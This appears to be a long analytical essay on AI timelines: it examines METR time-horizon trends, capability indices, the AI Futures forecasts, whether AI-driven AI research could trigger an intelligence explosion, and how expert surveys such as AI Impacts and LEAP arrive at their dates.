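A later check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports the growth rate more than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error of that size would move the formula's date by only 1.2 doublings, or five months at the four-month rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself.

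METR has also defended its use of an exponential curve by comparing it with linear and hyperbolic fits to the models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better. A curve that eventually levels off is harder to test, because its early part looks exponential and small changes in the data can greatly shift the predicted ceiling. METR saw no sign of a slowdown in its data. This is a good reason not to fit a ceiling, but there may still be one.

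### How often does the AI have to succeed?

A research programme that fails half the time may still be valuable if it can be repeated cheaply, but one that depends on hundreds of sequential steps needs each step to be much more reliable than 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a simple explanation for why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human, its success rate halves every time the task length increases by a fixed amount.

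Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of a little under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Requiring 99% success at 20,000 hours instead of 50% adds about six doublings, which take about two years at four months each or three and a half years at seven. With four-month doublings, the date moves from September 2029 to about September 2031, still far from the 2060s.

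METR replies that the trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar, and it expects the same of higher success rates. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. The delay calculated above therefore depends on reliability continuing to improve at the same pace as task length.

### Does the trend hold for real research work?

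METR itself lists several differences between its tasks and a job. Its human testers are like new hires who don't know the project, and an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. Jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. But METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels, so AI may be following the same trend there with a delay.

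Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data show both the level and the growth rate on METR's chart to be misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for flawed or ambiguous requests. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected a gap of up to a factor of ten between its testers and experts in a task's subject, which is too small to explain the whole discrepancy.

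The lower starting level alone delays the date by only a few years. If the 80% horizon is 16 minutes in October 2026, it needs about 16 doublings to reach 20,000 hours. It would get there in early 2032 if each doubling took four months, and in early 2036 if each took seven. For it to get there in 2065, each doubling would have to take about 29 months.

Naam's stronger claim is that growth in real work is slower too. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster progress on longer tasks. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They therefore did better on the longer group in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. In this range, the task length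 at which they reach a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

These findings are compatible if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing many short ones. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the mix may have changed as the agents improved. A few months of company data are too little to establish a doubling time, but they are better evidence than METR's task suite on whether the trend carries over to research.

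### A capability score as a second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and the ECI helps with this because harder benchmarks can extend the same scale.

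Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A single overall score doesn't show these differences, which matter because a scientist needs many abilities at once.

Epoch's index has no natural threshold for general AI. Its zero point and unit size are conventions, and its scores do not correspond to anything outside the benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian explain that Epoch gave up this link to combine many different tests. As a result, nobody can say whether an AI scientist would score 180 or 250. METR's measure, the length of tasks in hours, is imperfect, but a reader can at least imagine a ten-year project. A model with top marks on every benchmark in Epoch's index might also still lack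 an ability that none of them tests.

Forecasters can convert a threshold from METR's time-horizon measurements into ECI points. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 10.7 doublings are about 53 points. At 15 points a year, that would take about three and a half years, almost exactly the result of the calculation with a four-month doubling time. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models and METR measurements.

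The index is more useful for detecting a change of pace. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one.

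Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative and the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. If the pace of 29 points a year continued and the five-point rule still held, horizons would double about every two months. A later section examines how much of the acceleration came from AI doing AI research.

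### The AI Futures model

The best-known model based on METR's trend comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research makes AI ability increase extremely rapidly during 2027. The model's first major milestone is the automated coder, which an AI company has reached when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model uses METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute this would take, then estimates when a leading company would have that much.

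*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the date depends on judgement. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three working years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Under the simple formula, with a four-month doubling time, this brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, while Lifland chose 4.5.

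The authors have moved their dates in both directions. By the start of 2026, they expected automated coders well after the year in their scenario. Their median dates for automated coders then moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

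By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were openly critical of their original method. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether successive doublings will get faster. They might, because an AI that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. If the first doubling from 12 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches 20,000 hours in May 2028 and passes every finite length by mid-2029. If every doubling takes four months, it doesn't reach 20,000 hours until September 2029. The available data can't establish whether the 10% assumption is right.

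Other methods therefore use revenue or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method applies the same formula as before to the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift from an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings and gives May 2028. But current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study pointed to as little as 1.04, though METR thought its results were biased downwards, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

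Averages like these don't show how late forecasters think the milestone could come. In August, Kokotajlo was 90% confident that an automated coder would arrive by April 2030. For the same level of confidence, Halstead, whose median was January 2029, gave a date of January 2050, and Lifland gave October 2070. Lifland therefore saw a 10% chance that even this milestone, which concerns only software engineering, would come even later. All three forecasts assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

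The group also grades its scenario. In April it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August about 70% to 90% as fast. The group is assessing its own work, and its estimate of the overall pace depends on which events it chooses to count. Naam, by contrast, finds that the tasks in the original scenario are more than 100 times as long as those in real research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the fastest of their August forecasts, this had less than a 4% chance. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as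 AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work would arrive before 2028.

A result so unlikely under the model is evidence against the model as well as for earlier dates. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also moved towards earlier dates, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He warned that with exponential growth, small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

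## Could AI that does AI research bring the date forward?

Forecasters measured the growth of effective compute and time horizons in years when people did most AI research. If AI takes over more of that work, growth may speed up, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate would then give too late a date. Recent measurements already include part of this effect, because AI was helping its developers in 2025 and 2026, but a constant rate leaves out the effect of any further increase in that help.

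The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better software alone might cause one. Developers can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years to build.

### A simple model of the loop

AI labour improves AI software. Better software then adds to the labour, because the same computers can run more copies of a model or a more capable one. But each further improvement is harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard formula from the economics of innovation, which can be written as

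growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

A is software quality and E is the amount of research labour. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^β, because the easier improvements are gone. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so each doubling of A also doubles E and multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β).

The ratio r = λ ÷ β is called the returns to research effort. If r is above one, the added labour outweighs the added difficulty and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is one, growth continues at a constant rate. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress never stops.

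Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, or five years. If each takes 10% longer instead, the total time has no limit. With β at 1, these cases correspond to r of about 1.15 and 0.86, respectively.

| Number of doublings | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes six months | Each takes 10% longer |
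|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 months | 30 months | 37 months |
| 14 | 46 months | 7 years | 14 years |
| 30 | 57 months | 15 years | 82 years |
| Unlimited | 60 months | no limit | no limit |

In the earlier toy calculation, where transformative AI needs 1e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 14 doublings of effective compute remain at the end of 2026. Even the fading loop would produce them in 14 years without any new hardware, so a value of r slightly below one would not by itself delay the date to the 2060s. But the 14 years start only when AI does all of AI research, and the formula does not predict when that will happen.

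### Is r above one?

The best available estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend well below one, to 0.73 and 0.38.

Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training software. Progress would then become ten times faster within about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take five weeks. By the same arithmetic, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 19 months, which is impossible. At some point r must fall below one as AI approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before that.

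The inputs are also open to doubt. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers by counting the people who published in a field, which could bias the result either way.

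Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a more capable AI only as equivalent to more researchers, although one brilliant researcher may achieve something that any number of mediocre ones could not. The evidence favours acceleration after full automation, but much less firmly than one would think from the figure of 17 months.

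### How much AI research does AI already do?

The companies' own figures show a rapid change in how their researchers work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's merged code written by its model Claude rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to more than 90% by November.

Anthropic also rates its research work on a six-level scale of automation. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least at the next level down, where AI does large parts under close direction.

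In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in mid-August, and 5.7 by October. But in the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

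These figures measure activity, which is only loosely related to progress. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a workday to the count. The origin of the ideas is more informative. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who led the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

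OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of the team or 30% of the team's computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the first answer would mean that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That gain is large, but far smaller than the agents' share of working hours. OpenAI's version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures across the field since late 2024. The periods and models differ, but the comparison gives little sign that OpenAI's progress has doubled in speed.

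### Has the loop begun to accelerate progress?

The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. In November, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, but considers this figure very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, it adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that the true acceleration could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

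The measurement could exaggerate the change for two reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration.

Staff estimates are much higher and much less reliable. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report and for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

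Most of the acceleration has come from AI assisting researchers. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

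AI can speed up research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI alone can keep speeding up progress, without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues cite this paper for the judgement that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary level, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham also worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the paper and that assessment are not fully independent.

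Chan and 21 colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They note that in some tentative extrapolations, AI can complete AI research projects that take people months by mid-2028. These extrapolations use METR's time horizons with a doubling time of about three months. At that rate, the formula in the previous section reaches three working months in mid-2027, so the mid-2028 date leaves about a year's margin. But the date has the same weakness as any based on time horizons, because a months-long AI research project may require more judgement than METR's tasks.

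### What could slow the loop?

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of computers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

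Those researchers would also need computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu found that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove the limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. A counterargument is that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

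Research judgement is harder to measure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said that agents lack what the company calls research taste, and that people have to check their work closely before scaling it up. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. But Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed, and Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. One OpenAI researcher thought he was still the better judge of ideas but had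 no confidence that this would last.

Tasks that AI can't do become more important as it takes over the rest. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does the other four fifths. Cutting the human share to a tenth raises the limit to ten times, and cutting it to a hundredth raises it to a hundred. This is why AI can write 90% of a company's code without making its research ten times as fast. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people.

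By the same arithmetic, automating the last few tasks would bring the largest gains, so the modest acceleration so far is weak evidence of what would follow full automation. Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome the remaining bottlenecks. There is no data yet on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers there are. A large training run can last three months or more, which limits how often developers can produce an entirely new model. They can improve an existing model in the meantime, but nobody knows by how much.

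### Would the gains carry over to other sciences?

AI research is unusually well suited to automation. Most of it happens on computers, many results are quick to check, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff do it. An AI that became superhuman at this work might not be able to do biology or chemistry. It would not count as PASTA either, because PASTA is not limited to AI research.

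The effect on the date depends on what AI still lacks. If the main requirement is effective compute, as in Cotra's and Davidson's models, a feedback loop confined to AI research could make scientific AI arrive much sooner, because better algorithms would get more out of existing hardware. If AI has to learn scientific judgement from the results of laboratory work, faster AI research helps less. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction about training data. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts, which can be checked automatically, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower, costlier and less reliable feedback from the real world.

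A successful loop could also weaken this obstacle if automated researchers found ways for AI to learn from far fewer experiments, or built simulations that replaced some of them. This is plausible, but measurements of coding and model training can't establish it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much if physical experiments remain slow.

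The loop therefore affects the early part of the forecast more than the late part. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by 2028 has reason to expect scientific AI soon afterwards, unless its research skills prove hard to transfer to other sciences. But the loop would not start until AI had research judgement, so it gives little reason to move the date for anyone who thinks AI will lack that judgement for decades.

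## What dates do surveys of experts give, and why do they differ so much?

Extrapolating a trend requires deciding how much compute or what time horizon would be enough for an AI scientist, and no measurement settles that. In surveys, experts make that judgment themselves and give only years and probabilities. Recent answers range from "it already exists" to the last years of this century. Experts do disagree about AI, but much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded.

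The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to four groups, including the participants in a conference on general AI and the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and 170 people replied. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom used the weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. Their sample may also be biased toward early dates, because people who attend a conference on general AI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. Among the most-cited researchers, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050, but only 29 of them answered.

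### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting researchers who have recently published papers, whether or not they are interested in general AI. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 it has drawn on six leading venues. It also uses the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task.

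| Survey taken | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the date for the 2024 round comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. Some accounts give 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 round because Grace and colleagues later cleaned the data again and slightly changed their code. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, so Sarma and colleagues, writing earlier that year, still treated 2047 as the latest figure.

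Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly moved. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) described the forecast as about eight years shorter, but that was mostly because six years had passed. The large change came a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it is hard to trace to any specific change in what researchers expected. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones in both 2022 and 2023. Those moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. The wider choice of venues in the later survey doesn't seem to be responsible either, since it had no notable effect on opinion.

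Respondents gave the most recent date in December 2024, two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Leading models have since passed 12 hours. Many of the same researchers might give an earlier date today, but the past shifts in the table are too irregular to use for estimating how much earlier.

### How thousands of answers become one date

Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves by averaging probabilities rather than dates. This matters when a few people give extreme answers. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the group's median date is 2045. If the third researcher decides that HLMI is impossible and answers 0%, the average for 2045 falls to 47% and the median moves somewhat later. If Grace and colleagues averaged dates instead,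 a single answer of the year 3000 could move the result by centuries.

The averaged curve mixes each expert's own uncertainty with disagreement between experts. In the 2023 survey it reached 10% in 2027, which would happen if every researcher thought there was a 10% chance, but also if one in ten was certain and the rest saw no chance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates these two sources of variation in LEAP, a recurring survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Across all the survey's questions, each source accounted for about half of the total. If AI researchers are similar, the typical respondent is a good deal more confident than the averaged curve suggests, and many of them must be wrong.

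A larger sample does not reduce this disagreement. The error margin around the 2023 median was narrower than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this reflects a more precise estimate of the average opinion, not closer agreement among researchers. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. Of 671 respondents, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

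Fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, the first of the two steps that Adamczewski examined, can also produce a date that the respondent never gave. Half of the respondents are asked for the probability of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who answers 5%, 15% and 40% has not said when the probability reaches 50%. That year comes from extending the fitted curve beyond 50 years, and a differently shaped curve through the same three points would give a different year.

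### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues instead give the other half of the respondents the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and ask how many years it will take to reach each. A consistent person would give the same forecast under either version. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance 17 years away, in about 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

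Respondents received one of the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. The 17-year difference between their answers is larger than the shift between any two consecutive rounds of the survey, and nearly as large as the total shift from 2016 to 2024. If AI Impacts had used only one version, it could have reported in 2023 either that researchers expected HLMI in 2040 or that they agreed with Karnofsky's forecast of about 2060, depending on which version it chose.

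One guess is that asking for the year when HLMI becomes 50% likely leads people to take its arrival for granted, while asking about the next ten years lets them say that the chance is small. Grace and colleagues saw the same effect in earlier rounds and don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The move toward earlier dates does not depend on that choice, since even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate from the year before.

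### Asking about tasks and asking about occupations

The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labor is larger still. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 survey gave full automation a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years after their date for HLMI. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and about a century in 2022. It was already present in the first round, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

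Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap without choosing between them. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so some respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters when answering about occupations. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Finally, respondents reach the question about full automation after dating the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and naming an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they already have a difficult case in mind.

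Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents had named as difficult to automate. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77, ahead of health care, management and the arts. A fair number of AI researchers thus expect science to be among the last kinds of work to be automated. For them, the late date for full automation may be close to their date for AI that can do science unaided, and the HLMI date would be too early.

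If the HLMI date is a cautious date for PASTA, then so is 2098, the date for full automation of labor. Both dates could be valid upper bounds, and the earlier one would then be more useful. But the two dates come from random samples of the same population answering nearly the same question, and a population with consistent views would not give answers 56 years apart.

Grace conceded in 2022 that the headline figure was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. Her team's published figures for 2023 allow a rough estimate of the bias. The HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047. The curve for full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and a straight line between those points puts it at about 15% in 2047. Weighted equally, the two curves give about a one-in-three chance by 2047 and a median some years later. A reader who thinks the sequence of occupations misled respondents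 would give the HLMI answers more weight. Even so, the survey supports a date in the 2040s much less firmly than its headline figure suggests.

### The LEAP panel and its hidden condition

LEAP surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and separately surveys superforecasters and the public. In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the arrival of AGI under a demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

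The institute asked experts how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert said 80%. It also asked when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. Experts gave a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 forecast is therefore conditional on the panel recognising AGI this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% accounts for the possibility that it does not.

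| By the year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Probability without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On this reading, experts give only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. Of the 40% that remains after 2065, half falls before 2100 and half is later or never.

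This is very close to the forecast Karnofsky made several years earlier, which gave about even odds by 2060. The panel's probabilities are higher at both ends of the range, with 20% by 2039 against his little over 10% by 2036, and 80% by 2100 against his two thirds. But Karnofsky was forecasting PASTA, which only has to automate research, while the panel was forecasting AGI that can do every desk job. The panel's dates apply to PASTA almost unchanged if research is one of the last jobs to be automated, but PASTA would probably arrive earlier if AI companies automate research first because they are trying hardest to do so.

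The superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. Together, these figures imply a 40% unconditional chance by 2047. If the superforecasters' uncertainty has the same shape as the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054.

These products are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question need not be the person with the median answer to the other. For example, three panellists might put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%. Assuming it does arrive by then, they might put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 50%, 20% and 80% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 80%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer if the people who are surest that AGI will come are also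 those who expect it soonest. That is plausible, but the published medians are not enough to confirm it.

### Why the panel is later than the trend

Extending METR's trend gives dates around 2030 even for very long software projects, so the median LEAP expert must expect either that the trend will slow or that the ability to complete such projects is a poor guide to AGI. Other answers from the same survey wave suggest that an expected slowdown is at least part of the explanation.

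When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run rate. But the median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so each would take between two and a half and a little over three years, four or five times as long as the doublings expected through 2026.

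Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2028, a much milder slowdown. Members of the public expected eight hours by 2037. These are again medians of separate questions, so the implied rates are rough. While the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the level the experts expected by the end of 2026. Those who answered in April could not take this into account.

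The panel is less conservative about AI's effects than about the date of AGI. The institute asked experts where AI would rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of historical importance. On average, they gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and a further 11% chance that it would rank higher, with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 35% chance of something like Karnofsky's transformative AI by 2040, compared with about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by then.

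The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, which may explain some of the difference. Many experts may also think AI could transform the world while still falling short of the 90th percentile in some occupations. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the expected rank rose in both groups, about twice as much for the superforecasters as for the experts.

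### A forecast of a vote

Checking in 2050 whether AI beats the 90th percentile in every occupation would take an enormous testing programme. LEAP avoids this by letting its panel decide whether AGI exists. This makes the question answerable, but respondents are then predicting other experts' opinions. Panellists might be slow to concede that AGI has arrived, or might concede it early because an impressive product has just come out.

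Such questions are also easy to misreport. An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the best description. The Forecasting Research Institute at first wrongly presented the predicted shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. If every panellist expected 25% of the panel to choose "rapid", this would appear as a 25% chance of rapid progress, even if all of them were nearly certain that the majority would choose something else. Similarly, an election candidate whom everybody expects to get 40% of the vote against a single opponent has far less than a 40% chance of winning. A comment below the institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits the blogger titotal with a full account of the error and notes that the institute revised its report.

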